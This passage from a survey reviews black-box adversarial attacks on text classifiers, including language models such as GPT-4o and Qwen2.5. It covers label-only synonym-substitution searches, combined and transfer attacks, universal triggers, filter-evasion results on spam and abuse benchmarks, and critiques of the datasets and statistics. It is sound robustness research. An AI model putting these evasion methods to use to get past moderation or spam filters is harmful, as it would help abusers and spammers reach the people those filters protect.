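For the third step, Maheshwary and colleagues use a genetic search. Singh's GAversary selects texts by how they move the victim model's scores, but this attacker can't see scores, so it selects texts that are closer in meaning to the original. The attacker can compute that similarity without the victim model, and needs queries only to check that the label is still wrong. The search can still take many queries. To improve one word, the attack tries the original word and then up to 50 synonyms. It does this for every changed word to create the first population, and it may run for 100 generations.

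### Spending fewer queries

Two methods from 2022 replace the population with a single text and try to work out which way to move it. Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer*, describe each changed word by a vector p_i, the difference between the embeddings of the new word and the old one. The attack looks for vectors that minimise

−λ₁ Sim(x, x′) + λ₂ Σ ‖p_i‖² + λ₃ Σ ‖p_i‖

while the label stays wrong. The λ's are fixed weights. The second term favours synonyms close to the original words. The third pushes small differences all the way to zero, which restores the original word.

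TextHoaxer finds a direction by making a small random change to all the vectors and converting the result back into words. It then moves the vectors in the direction of that change if the new text is closer in meaning to the original, or in the opposite direction if it is further away. On short film reviews with BERT as the victim model, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words with an average similarity of 0.67, compared with 14.5% and 0.63 for the genetic search.

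Ye, Chen and colleagues, in *LeapAttack*, get a direction from the labels themselves. For each changed word, the attacker tries k synonyms. Synonym l gets μ_l = +1 if the label stays wrong and −1 if it becomes right again, and d_l is the step in embedding space from the current word to that synonym. The estimated direction is

g = 1/(k − 1) · Σ (μ_l − μ̄) d_l

where μ̄ is the average of the answers. The attacker then picks the synonym that lies most nearly in direction g.

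In the version with "chilly" and "curt", s is +0.3. The attacker replaces "curt" with "impolite", and the label stays positive. They then try "rude", since the candidates include the original word, and the label turns negative. In the toy classifier a word's first embedding number is its weight, so the two steps are +0.3 and −1.2. The average answer is 0, and g = (+1)(0.3) + (−1)(−1.2) = +1.5. From two labels, the attacker has learned that larger weights help, which a white-box attacker would have read from the gradient.

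If both tests had returned the same label, every μ_l would equal the average and g would be zero. LeapAttack makes this less likely by restoring as many original words as it can before each estimate, which brings the text close to the boundary.

*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) saves queries by relying on similarity where possible. Earlier attacks fix the order for restoring the original words once, but HQA-Attack recalculates the best word to restore next after each restoration, because each one changes how similar the text is to the original. It then improves the remaining replacements in a random order that slightly favours those already close to the original words.

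For each of these positions, the attacker tests a few random synonyms and keeps the most similar one that still leaves the label wrong, which the paper calls a transition word. The attacker then compares synonyms of the transition word to see which direction raises the similarity, and picks a candidate in that direction. Unlike LeapAttack's estimate, this comparison requires no queries, so the attacker queries the victim model only to test the transition words and confirm the final choice.

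Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object that all these methods are greedy. They choose a word for one position, move on to the next and rarely go back, so they can miss good combinations. Their method, *LBA*, samples from the possible texts instead. At each step, it randomly picks one of the positions that the random start changed, including those it has already revised, and proposes a random synonym for it.

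Before querying the model, LBA decides whether the proposal is worth testing. It scores both the proposed text and the current one by multiplying two parts. The first is quality, which gives half its weight to the number of original words kept and the rest to similarity in meaning, grammar and fluency. The second is how often changes at that position have so far coincided with a wrong label. LBA divides the proposal's score by the current text's score, adjusts the ratio for the change in similarity and caps it at 1. It then draws a random number between 0 and a fixed maximum, and accepts the proposal for testing if the ratio is larger.

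If the maximum is 1, for example, a proposal with a ratio of 0.6 has a 60% chance of acceptance. Only accepted proposals go to the victim model, so rejecting a poor one uses no queries. The random draw also sometimes accepts a worse text, which can help when the search is stuck. In the printed formula, the fluency part rises as the wording becomes less natural, presumably because of a sign error.

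LBA's queries succeed more often when it also considers the track record. On short film reviews, 29% of accepted proposals then fooled BERT, compared with 22% when LBA judged proposals on quality alone.

### Why the attacks that see less seem to win

The LBA paper compares these methods on 500 film reviews from the MR dataset, which average 20 words. The victim model was BERT, and each attack could make at most 50 queries per review, less than half the 110 that TextFooler normally uses on such texts.

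| Attack | Sees | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBA | label | 90.66% | 14.0% | 0.85 |
| TextHoaxer | label | 90.66% | 21.6% | 0.79 |
| LeapAttack | label | 90.66% | 23.6% | 0.77 |
| HQA-Attack | label | 90.66% | 25.2% | 0.76 |
| Genetic search (Maheshwary) | label | 90.66% | 31.0% | 0.72 |
| TextBugger | scores | 32.57% | 10.2% | 0.93 |
| TextFooler | scores | 13.69% | 11.4% | 0.88 |

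TextFooler receives more information from each query, yet it succeeds on less than a sixth as many reviews, mainly because it starts from the original review, which the classifier labels correctly. It spends about 21 queries ranking the words, which leaves about 29 for testing replacements, and a single word may have up to 50 candidates. The attack fails if the queries run out before the label flips.

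The label-only attacks begin by replacing words at random until the label flips, which often takes few queries. Ye, Chen and colleagues point out in the LeapAttack paper that this initialisation determines whether an attack succeeds, and that the later steps affect only the quality of the text. All five attacks use the same random start, so they have the same success rate. The figure of 90.66% therefore measures how well random synonym replacement works on BERT. LBA's sampling affects only the last two columns.

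The other reason is that the test doesn't limit how many words an attack may change. In a 20-word review, the genetic search replaces about six words, LBA just under three and TextFooler just over two. The comparison favors TextFooler, because its average covers only the few reviews it flipped, which are presumably the easiest.

Confidence scores may still be useful. An attacker who sees them also sees the label, so they could run LBA too, or start from random replacements and use the scores to repair the text. TextFooler also narrows the gap as the query budget grows. Its success rate rises to 51.87% with 100 queries and 73.24% with 150, while the label-only rate rises only to 94.61%.

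LBA's advantage is clearest when few queries are allowed. With 50 queries, it changes 14.0% of the words, about as few as HQA-Attack changes with 150 (14.4%), although HQA-Attack's texts are slightly closer in meaning to the originals. When both methods use 150 queries, their texts have the same similarity to the originals, 0.87.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues also attacked three older language models used as classifiers, again with 50 queries. On the same dataset, the success rate was 89.58% against LLaMA 2, 96.61% against Vicuna and 71.68% against a small version of GPT-4o. Attacks on the GPT-4o model needed heavier editing, with LBA changing 19.8% of the words and HQA-Attack 31.8%.

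A high success rate also counts texts whose sentiment really has changed. When the team used GPT-4o to label the reviews that LBA had altered to fool BERT, 66.2% received their original label, compared with 91.5% of unaltered reviews. This suggests that about a quarter of LBA's successes on this dataset are not adversarial examples, although some of them may have fooled GPT-4o too.

### OASIS: three attacks in sequence

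OASIS, which Chen and colleagues introduced in August 2026, combines existing label-only attacks. The team noticed that different attacks succeed on partly different texts, so a second attack can work on some texts where the first failed. OASIS runs three attacks in a fixed order. Each starts from the original text and uses what is left of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. The sequence stops as soon as one attack produces a text that flips the label, changes at most 10% of the words and has a similarity of at least 0.9.

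To choose the sequence, the team took seven attacks and searched the possible ordered trios with a genetic algorithm. They judged each trio on 100 film reviews with BERT as the victim model, by its success rate and by the share of words it changed. Eleven trios offered the best trade-offs between the two measures, and the team picked the one that came closest to the best value of both. They then used this trio unchanged on every other dataset and model:

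- HQA-Attack goes first.
- VIWHard goes second. It trains a model of its own to guess which words are important, so it needs no queries for that step.
- TextHacker goes third. Yu, Wang and colleagues, in *TextHacker*, learn the importance of each word from the label changes that their substitutions cause.

HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack were the strongest attacks individually, but they were not the best combination of three because they tended to succeed on the same texts.

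The genetic algorithm was probably unnecessary. Seven attacks give only 210 ordered trios, fewer than the 300 evaluations that a population of 30 allows over 10 generations. Each attack starts again from the original text, so the results of running all seven once on the 100 reviews could have been used to estimate how any trio would perform.

The table shows success rates on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and Qwen2.5 is a large language model that the team attacked both as a zero-shot classifier and after fine-tuning.

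| Attack | CNN | DistilBERT | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 52.3% | 44.8% | 48.7% | 42.0% |
| HQA-Attack | 36.5% | 43.8% | 18.5% | 37.5% |
| VIWHard | 32.9% | 25.8% | 45.4% | 17.7% |
| TextHacker | 22.4% | 15.1% | 17.1% | 18.7% |
| LeapAttack | 36.5% | 18.7% | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 34.1% | 36.6% | 11.6% | 29.2% |
| LimeAttack | 35.3% | 31.6% | 47.2% | 22.9% |

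These rates are far below the 90% in the LBA experiment, even though the attacks had 20 times as many queries. The limits on word changes and similarity probably explain most of the gap. A limit of 10% allows one replacement in a sentence of 10 to 19 words and none in a shorter one. OASIS changed 6% to 7% of the words on average, which suggests that most of its successes replaced a single word.

No single attack is best in every setting. LimeAttack and VIWHard, which identify important words before changing anything, do best on zero-shot Qwen2.5. HQA-Attack reaches only 18.5% there, but it is the best single attack on the fine-tuned version of the same model. This supports combining methods, since an attacker may not know what kind of classifier they face.

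The size of OASIS's advantage is less certain. It beats the best single attack in the table by about 16 points on the CNN and 4.5 on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, but by only 1.0 on DistilBERT and 1.5 on the zero-shot model. With 1,000 test texts, a success rate near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the smaller gains could be chance. On the fine-tuned model, combining the three strongest single attacks gave a success rate of 40.1%, only slightly below OASIS, and combining three random attacks gave 34.5%.

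The comparisons also leave out an obvious alternative, running HQA-Attack three times. HQA-Attack starts from random replacements, so a new run could succeed where the first one failed. Some of OASIS's advantage may come from making three attempts, regardless of which attacks it uses.

The limits also do not guarantee a readable text. One of the paper's successful examples begins "coldly are now two signs", where "coldly" presumably replaced "there".

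### Transfer from substitute models

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, more than a third of the practitioners said outsiders could not query their system at all. Against such a system, outsiders can only try a transfer attack.

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prepares texts against four substitute models at once. When the victim is BERT, the substitutes are an LSTM, a CNN and two models related to BERT. The attacker has full access to the substitutes and uses their confidence scores. For each substitute, the attacker subtracts the highest score of any wrong label from the score of the correct label, then tries to minimize the weighted sum of the four differences.

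Nobody knows in advance which substitute most resembles the victim, so the attack uses four sets of weights, chosen to be as unlike one another as possible. For each set, it ranks the words by the effect of deleting them and replaces them until it has changed 20% of the text. It then restores the least useful replacements until no more than 15% of the words are different, which can correct a poor ranking. Ten rounds for each set of weights produce 40 candidate texts.

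The last step picks the ten candidates most likely to transfer. The attacker makes further small changes to each candidate and checks whether the substitute models still misclassify it. A text that fools them only in one exact wording probably depends on their peculiarities, so it is less likely to fool an unfamiliar model.

The table compares the method with two earlier transfer attacks and several query attacks. All of them target BERT on MR, a dataset of short film reviews.

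| Attack | Kind | Texts submitted to BERT, at most | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack | transfer | 10 | 70.2% |
| HAWR | transfer | 10 | 38.0% |
| Ensemble | transfer | 10 | 19.1% |
| LeapAttack | label-only | 100 | 63.1% |
| HQA-Attack | label-only | 100 | 61.4% |
| TextFooler | score-based | 100 | 47.1% |
| TextBugger | score-based | 100 | 45.9% |

SEP-Attack counts as successful if any of its ten texts fools the victim, so it isn't strictly an attack without queries. If the ten attempts were independent, an 11% success rate for each would give a combined rate of 70%. The texts are similar to one another, so the true rate for a single attempt is probably above 11%, but it must be below 70.2%. The distinction matters less to a spammer, who can send all ten versions without needing to know which one arrived, than to someone who has only one chance to post a comment.

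With 100 queries on the same dataset, the LBA paper reports success rates of 93.57% for LeapAttack and 51.87% for TextFooler, a gap of 42 points. In this table, the gap is only 16 points. The two teams used different BERT classifiers and test samples, but if the 15% limit on changed words applied to every attack in the table, that would explain the label-only methods' smaller lead.

SEP-Attack's choice of weights and candidates contributes little to its success rate. On AG News, the attack succeeded on 58.8% of the texts, compared with 57.3% when the weights were random and 58.4% when it skipped the final selection. The paper reports a larger benefit on Yelp, where the full method scores 99.1% in this test. But the paper's main results give 93.0% for the same attack, so the final selection may add only 0.3 points on Yelp. Most of the attack's success must come from other parts of the method,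 perhaps from changing too many words and then restoring some.

Liu and colleagues also submitted altered Yelp reviews to two commercial sentiment services. SEP-Attack fooled Alibaba's on 64.1% of the reviews and Google's on 75.3%. With 100 queries, HQA-Attack fooled Alibaba's on 55.4% and Google's on 37.1%. Against GPT-3.5, the transfer rate on Yelp was 64.4%. Training a classifier on adversarial examples gives it some protection. On AG News, SEP-Attack's success rate was only 33.3% against a BERT that the team had trained on examples from HotFlip.

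Texts from an ordinary attack, which isn't designed to transfer, work much less well on other models. Xu and colleagues tested a BERT classifier on reviews that three attacks had altered to fool their CNN and BiLSTMs. BERT's accuracy fell less than that of the original victims. TextFooler, which had produced the best texts, had the least effect on BERT, and TYC, which changes the embeddings and then looks for nearby words, had the most.

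Xu's team inspected TextFooler's texts and found that it changes as few words as possible and stops as soon as the label flips. The scores for the two labels were often very close. Another classifier has a slightly different decision boundary, so it may still label the text correctly.

The same thing happened to the transfer attacker in the soup example. After "rude" became "curt", the substitute's total for the review was +0.2, just enough to flip its label, but the victim's total was still −0.5. Suppose the substitute also gives "chilly" a weight of 0. If the attacker then replaces "cold" with "chilly" as well, the substitute's total rises to +1.2 and the victim's to +0.3, so both models misclassify the review. The first swap had already flipped the substitute's label, so the second only adds a margin for the differences between the two models.

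TYC's better transfer is harder to interpret because, at the strongest level of attack, its altered reviews shared few phrases with the originals and had an average similarity close to zero. If an attack turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, BERT is right to change the label, but the change still counts as successful transfer.

### Universal triggers

A universal trigger, the text form of a universal attack, is a short phrase that misleads a classifier when added to almost any input. The attacker usually searches for it on a model they have full access to. Using the trigger against a different model is another form of transfer attack.

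A trigger is easy to find for the toy classifier. Putting "good good" in front of a review adds 2.0 to s, whatever the review contains. This takes the soup review from −1.7 to +0.3, and it flips every negative review with a total above −2.0. In a real classifier the effect of a phrase depends on the words around it, so the attacker looks for one that works on average. If D is a collection of texts and ŷ is the label the attacker wants, the best trigger t minimises

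the average over x in D of L(F(t; x), ŷ)

where t; x is the trigger followed by the text, and L measures how far the classifier's output is from ŷ. Wallace and colleagues published a method for this in 2019. It starts with arbitrary words and uses the gradient, computed over many texts, to replace them one position at a time. One of the triggers it found for sentiment analysis was "zoning tapping fiennes", which turned positive film reviews negative.

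*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reruns this method on film-review sentences from SST and compares it with simpler ways of choosing three words. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews.

| Words added at the front | How the researchers chose them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 91.0% |
| bad, much, characters | most frequent words in negative reviews | 38.1% |
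| bad bad bad | by hand | 37.8% |
| pointless sooooo lifeless | random sampling, keeping the most effective | 11.3% |
| sucks lifeless lifeless | Wallace and colleagues' method | 8.6% |

Using the gradient worked only slightly better than random sampling. An attacker without access to a model's parameters might therefore find a trigger almost as good by querying the model for its confidence scores.

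Nonsense phrases are easy to spot, so Arockiaraj and colleagues looked for triggers that read more naturally. They allowed only common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun. They also used the language model GPT-2 to penalise unlikely phrases, and kept the five best partial triggers at each step. Their triggers included "irredeemably disgusting garbage" for positive reviews and "wondrously radiant vitality" for negative ones. The most effective triggers reduced accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones.

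These phrases read better, but they are weaker evidence of a fault in the classifier. "Zoning tapping fiennes" expresses no opinion, so a classifier that changes its label because of it is clearly wrong. A review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and then praises the film contradicts itself, and a human reader might also hesitate over its label.

The team then retrained the classifier, repeatedly generating new triggers and adding them to the training texts. This raised its accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%, still slightly worse than guessing between the two labels.

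## The benchmark datasets, from Yelp reviews to news topics

Most of the success rates reported so far come from the same few public datasets of reviews, news items and questions. Researchers built nearly all of these datasets to compare classifiers on ordinary text, not to test attacks.

### Yelp Polarity

The Yelp reviews in most attack papers come from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), in which Zhang, Zhao and LeCun wanted to show that a network could classify text by reading single characters. Such networks need a lot of training data, and most public datasets of the time were too small.

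Yelp Full and Yelp Polarity were both made from 1,569,264 reviews that Yelp had released for a 2015 contest. In Yelp Full, the classifier has to predict the number of stars, from one to five, while in Yelp Polarity it only has to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Yelp Polarity has 280,000 training reviews and 19,000 test reviews for each label, or 560,000 and 38,000 in total.

Papers differ on which reviews count as positive. Zhang and colleagues write that one and two stars are negative and that three and four are positive, which would leave out every five-star review. The TensorFlow dataset catalogue and *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) repeat this description. But Jin and colleagues count four and five stars as positive, as do Maheshwary and colleagues.

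The data show that four and five stars is the correct definition of a positive review. Davidg707, a user of the dataset-hosting website Hugging Face, checked this in *Fix definition of positive/negative* by looking for the test reviews of Yelp Polarity in Yelp Full, which records the stars. All the negative reviews found there had one or two stars, and all the positive ones had four or five. The check covers only reviews that are in both test sets, but a fifth of the reviews in Yelp Full have three stars, so if Yelp Polarity contained three-star reviews, some should have matched. The mistake may come from the data files, which number the stars from 0 to 4, so four and five stars appear as 3 and 4.

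Three-star reviews are therefore missing from Yelp Polarity, which makes the task much easier. The lowest error rates in the 2015 paper were 4.4% on Yelp Polarity, from a simple model that counts words and short phrases, and 38% on Yelp Full. An attack on Yelp Polarity usually starts from a clearly positive or negative review, so it provides little evidence about mixed reviews on which people might disagree.

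### Six other datasets

IMDB, which Maas and colleagues published in 2011, consists of 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing. Its labels also come from ratings. Reviews rated 4 or lower out of 10 are negative, those rated 7 or higher are positive, and the dataset leaves out the ones in between.

MR, which Pang and Lee published in 2005, has about 10,000 single sentences from reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. Each sentence takes its label from the review's overall verdict on the film. SST-2 is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of the MR sentences and the phrases inside them, relabeled by paid workers. Results on MR and SST-2 are therefore not independent. Chen and colleagues used MR to choose OASIS's sequence of attacks and then treated SST-2 as a new dataset, even though it differs from MR mainly in its labels.

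AG News and Yahoo Answers are topic datasets by Zhang and colleagues. For AG News, they took the four largest categories from a collection of 496,835 articles and kept only each article's title and short description. For Yahoo Answers, they took the ten largest categories from 4,483,032 questions and joined each question to its best answer. In one attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, replacing "computer" with "machinery" changed the predicted topic of a question about antivirus programs from Technology to Music.

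The fake-news dataset comes from a contest on the data science website Kaggle. The classifier uses an article's title and full text to predict whether it is fake.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Training texts | Test texts | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp Polarity | opinion in a review | 2 | 560,000 | 38,000 | 133–153 |
| IMDB | opinion in a film review | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 215 |
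| MR | opinion in a film-review sentence | 2 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 18–20 |
| SST-2 | opinion in a film-review sentence | 2 | 70,000 | 2,000 | 8 |
| AG News | topic of a news item | 4 | 120,000 | 7,600 | 43–73 |
| Yahoo Answers | topic of a question | 10 | 1,400,000 | 60,000 | 112–151 |
| Kaggle fake news | real or fake article | 2 | 18,800 | 2,000 | 885 |

The ranges in the last column show how much the reported lengths differ between papers for the same dataset. For Yelp Polarity, Chen and colleagues give 133 words, Jin and colleagues give 152, and *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016) gives 153. Counting punctuation could explain a gap of that size. The soup review has 13 words, but 15 tokens if its two commas count. That is an increase of about 15%, the same as from 133 to 153.

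The differing averages for Yahoo Answers need another explanation, because the 2016 paper gives the highest figure for Yelp but the lowest for Yahoo, 112 words. Maheshwary's team gives 150 words, but for a version with only 16,000 questions, so the two papers may have measured different texts. For AG News, the average of 73 words given by Fang and colleagues is probably an error, because Jin's team gives 43 and the two teams' other five averages are identical.

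The average of 8 words for SST-2 is also misleading, because most of its training texts are phrases cut from longer sentences, whereas attacks normally target whole sentences. One of the OASIS examples, for example, has more than 20 words.

Averages also don't show how much lengths vary within a dataset. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting adversarial texts, gives a median of 161 words for IMDB reviews, although the mean is 215. Some researchers also filter by length. Xu's team, for example, kept only Yelp reviews of at most 50 tokens.

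The reported dataset sizes also vary. Zhang's paper describes 5,000 test questions for each of Yahoo Answers' ten topics, or 50,000 in total, but its table lists 60,000. Maheshwary's team lists 18,000 test reviews for Yelp and 12,000 for IMDB. Their table also gives two sentence-pair datasets exactly the same sizes as AG News and Yahoo Answers, so some of its entries are probably copying errors.

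### Why researchers keep using them

Labels are the main expense in building a dataset, but most of the labels here cost almost nothing because they already existed. Yelp users had given star ratings with their reviews, and people who asked questions on Yahoo had chosen a topic for each one. Only SST-2 required people to read and label texts specifically for the dataset.

Reusing a dataset also makes it easier to compare attacks. Jin and colleagues published their code, their trained classifiers and the 1,000 test texts they had attacked from each dataset. Maheshwary and colleagues attacked the same texts. Their table has the same after-attack accuracies for TextFooler on BERT as Jin's paper, so they apparently copied those results instead of rerunning TextFooler. Anyone who chose a new dataset would have to train the classifiers and rerun every earlier attack.

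The TextAttack library provides BERT classifiers already trained on these datasets. Fang's team used these classifiers in 2023, as did the *RTD-Guard* team in 2026.

Newer papers mostly use the same datasets. Chen's team tested OASIS on MR, SST-2, AG News, Yahoo Answers and Yelp in August 2026, and *RTD-Guard* uses IMDB, AG News and Yelp. Three other 2026 attacks, LBA, SEP-Attack and GAversary, use sentences from film reviews. The victim models have changed much more than the texts. For example, OASIS attacks Qwen2.5, a large language model, with sentences that researchers first published in 2005.

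### How much a sample of 500 texts can show

Attacking all 38,000 Yelp test reviews at several hundred queries each would take millions of queries, so researchers draw a random sample, usually of 500 or 1,000 texts.

A success rate from a sample is only an estimate. If the true rate is p and the attack runs on n texts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 500, this is 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The measured rate will fall within about two standard errors of the true one 95% of the time:

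| True success rate | Margin with 500 texts | Margin with 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±4.4 points | ±3.1 points |
| 70% | ±4.0 points | ±2.8 points |
| 90% | ±2.6 points | ±1.9 points |

The margin is slightly wider in practice, because n includes only the texts that the classifier got right before the attack. With an accuracy of 86%, typical for BERT on MR, a sample of 500 leaves 430 texts to attack, and the margin at a 50% success rate becomes 4.7 points.

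A comparison of two attacks carries the uncertainty of both. If each runs on a different set of 500 texts and succeeds about half the time, the difference between their success rates has a margin of error of 6.2 points. Running both on the same texts can cut that margin by more than half. Suppose they have the same result on 450 of the 500, while attack A alone succeeds on 30 and attack B alone on 20. A then leads by 2 points with a margin of 2.8, so its lead could still be chance.

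Shared samples also have a drawback. If Jin's 1,000 Yelp reviews happen to be unusually easy to attack, every paper that reuses them will overstate its attack's success rate. Neither more papers using the same reviews nor repeated runs will correct the error. Chen and colleagues average their results over three runs, which evens out the random choices an attack makes but does not enlarge the sample.

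Sampling error can't explain every discrepancy. Jin's team reports that its LSTM classified 99.9% of the fake-news test set correctly, but only 94.0% of the 1,000 articles sampled from it. An accuracy of 99.9% on about 2,000 articles means two or three errors, but 94.0% on the sample means 60 errors, so the two figures cannot both describe the same classifier on the same test set.

### Objections to the datasets

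Star ratings are noisy labels. A reviewer may praise the food but give two stars because of the parking, and a classifier that labels the text positive is then arguably right. The problem seems small for Yelp Polarity, since the best network in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* disagreed with the label on only 2.9% of the test reviews, which would be very unlikely if many labels were arbitrary. Attacks also start only from texts where the classifier's prediction matches the label, which removes many of the doubtful cases.

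Yahoo Answers is worse in this respect, since the same network got 24.9% of the questions wrong. Many questions could fit several topics. When an attack moves one of these from Health to Sports, for example, a human reader might accept either label for the original or the altered question.

A more basic complaint is that these tasks have no realistic attacker. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, surveyed earlier attack papers and found that most of them tested tasks unrelated to security, such as sentiment analysis, but presented the results as a security problem. It is hard to see why anyone would disguise their own complaint about a restaurant so that software counts it as praise. Spammers and people posting abuse, by contrast, have an obvious reason to try to fool a classifier.

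Those critics accept that the same attacks are useful for other purposes, such as explaining a classifier's decisions or testing how it handles unfamiliar wording. In their view, a success rate on Yelp is informative about the classifier but should not be read as an estimate of how often a spammer would succeed.

Sentiment datasets are also poorly suited to testing attacks that replace words, because a single adjective often decides the label. In TCAB, a collection of completed attacks on several datasets, human raters gave the original label to 51% of the altered sentiment texts they checked and 81% of the altered abusive ones.

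All seven datasets in the table are in English, which Fang and colleagues list as a limitation of their experiments. Zhang's team built a dataset from Chinese news, Sogou News, but converted the characters to Pinyin, a romanised spelling, so that models for English could process it. They had to leave it out of their synonym tests because they had no Chinese thesaurus. The search methods used in synonym substitution attacks would work in any language, but the attacker also needs good synonym lists and a sentence encoder for that language.

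### Have the models seen the test texts before?

All five datasets in the OASIS experiments were public by 2015, long before Qwen2.5 existed, so its training data may include the reviews, possibly with their labels. If the model relies on a memorised review, changing a few words might break the match and make the attack look stronger than it is. But the attack will look weaker than it is if the model still recognises the altered review.

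The published success rates cannot show which of these happens, if either. A fairer test would be to attack reviews written after the model's training ended and compare the results with those on the old reviews.

There is better evidence of overlap in smaller classifiers. Fang and colleagues report that TextAttack's BERT model labels 96.9% of their MR test sentences correctly. The BERT model that Jin's team trained reached 85.8%. The 11-point gap is suspicious because both classifiers are of the same type.

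The most likely explanation is that MR has no official split into training and test sentences, so each team makes its own. Jin's team used a random 90% for training. If someone downloads a classifier trained on one such split and tests it on another, it will already have trained on about nine in ten of the "test" sentences. It is probably more confident about those sentences than about new ones, which would change how hard they are to attack. Yelp and IMDB have fixed test sets, so this mistake is easier to avoid with them.

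### Advbench: tasks with a real attacker

Chen, Gao and their co-authors responded to their own criticism with Advbench, a collection of ten existing datasets for five security tasks. They fine-tuned BERT on each dataset and gave the attacks only the predicted label, which is all a person trying to get past a filter would see.

They also wrote a simple attack, ROCKET, to imitate what ordinary users do. It adds harmless words to the beginning or end of the text, then inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters in randomly chosen words until the label changes. It needs no synonym list or language model, and its changes don't have to be hard to notice. The table gives BERT's accuracy before the attacks and the success rates of TextFooler and ROCKET.

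| Task | Dataset | BERT's accuracy | TextFooler | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable news | LUN | 99.2% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| Satirical news | SATNews | 96.6% | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| Unverified product reviews | Amazon-LB | 92.1% | 9.0% | 38.7% |
| Computer-written reviews | CGFake | 99.1% | 18.2% | 97.2% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | HSOL | 95.7% | 10.4% | 72.4% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | Jigsaw2018 | 95.5% | 12.5% | 64.2% |
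| Spam | SpamAssassin | 99.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Spam | Enron | 99.7% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Sensitive company emails | EDENCE | 96.3% | 23.9% | 84.5% |
| Sensitive company emails | FAS | 97.8% | 17.4% | 82.0% |

The datasets only partly explain why TextFooler's results here differ so much from its 93% on Yelp. The attacker also could not see the confidence score, and TextFooler ranks words by changes in that score.

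ROCKET had no access to the classifier's scores either, but still did well on abuse, sensitive emails and computer-written reviews. Both attacks did poorly on spam and news. One reason may be that the texts under the two labels in those datasets come from very different sources. In the Enron dataset, the legitimate messages come from Enron employees' mailboxes and the spam from separate collections, so a classifier can use many clues besides the sales pitch and has an easier task than a filter for the general public would.

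Datasets for security tasks can also have poor labels. Amazon-LB labels reviews by whether they are verified, but an honest customer can write an unverified review.

### BODEGA: one score for success and similarity

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for classifiers that judge whether a text is credible. It has four tasks, with 400 to 416 texts to attack in each:

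- recognising articles from strongly partisan news outlets;
- recognising sentences that use propaganda techniques, such as flag-waving;
- deciding whether passages from Wikipedia support or refute a claim;
- recognising Twitter threads that start from a rumour.

In BODEGA, the attacker sees the classifier's confidence scores and knows its general design and training data. The benchmark counts queries but doesn't limit them. Researchers can attack all the texts or only the non-credible ones that the classifier has caught. The second option is closer to what a propagandist would do.

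Most papers fix a minimum similarity and report the success rate. Przybyła and colleagues object that nobody knows where to set the minimum, particularly for something as subtle as credibility. Their score for each text is instead a product:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

Confusion is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The character score is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits between the two texts to the length of the longer one.

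Turning "cold" into "chilly" takes four edits, and "rude" into "curt" takes three. The altered soup review has 66 characters, so its character score is 1 − 7/66, or 0.89. If the pair's BLEURT score were 0.80, the BODEGA score would be 0.72.

BODEGA averages this score over all attacked texts, counting failures as 0. An average of 0.5 could mean that half of the attacks succeeded with almost invisible changes, or that all of them succeeded with heavy changes. Researchers therefore also need the separate parts of the score, which BODEGA reports.

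Some of the design choices are debatable. Every article from a partisan outlet counts as non-credible, even a weather report. In the fact-checking task, the attacker may alter the Wikipedia evidence as well as the claim. Przybyła's team defends this by arguing that users write both. However, getting a misleading edit to stay on Wikipedia is much harder than rewording one's own post.

The team used BODEGA to compare BERT with the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, a family of open language models from Google. Attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful, which fits the finding by Howe's team that larger models are not reliably more robust.

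### TCAB: 1.5 million finished attacks

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) published the altered texts themselves in *TCAB*. They ran twelve attacks on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and XLNet, with at most 500 queries per text, and kept the 1,504,607 attempts that changed the classifier's label. The source texts come from three sentiment datasets (IMDB, SST-2 and tweets about climate change) and three abuse-detection datasets (comments from Wikipedia, Twitter and news sites). In the abuse-detection datasets, they attacked only toxic comments that the classifier had labelled correctly, since few people would want to make a polite comment look toxic.

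The collection is meant to help defenders detect an attack and identify the tool that produced it. A baseline system by Asthana and colleagues distinguished altered from unaltered texts 91.7% of the time, and correctly identified the attack, or the absence of one, 66.7% of the time.

TCAB is less suitable for measuring a new classifier's robustness. Its texts succeeded against three particular models, so running them on another model is a transfer attack. A model that resists them may still be vulnerable to an attack that queries it directly.

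## Whether altered texts keep their meaning

Researchers usually count an attack as successful whenever it changes the classifier's label, but the new label is a mistake only if people would still give the altered text its original label. A success rate computed without human readers therefore includes an unknown number of altered texts that the classifier labeled correctly.

### Hard cases

Xu and colleagues warn about changing "good" to "tolerable". Whether this change alters a review's label depends on the rest of the text. "The dessert was tolerable" is no longer praise, but if the review also calls the staff wonderful, most readers would probably still label it positive. They might not if the sentence about the dessert is the whole review.

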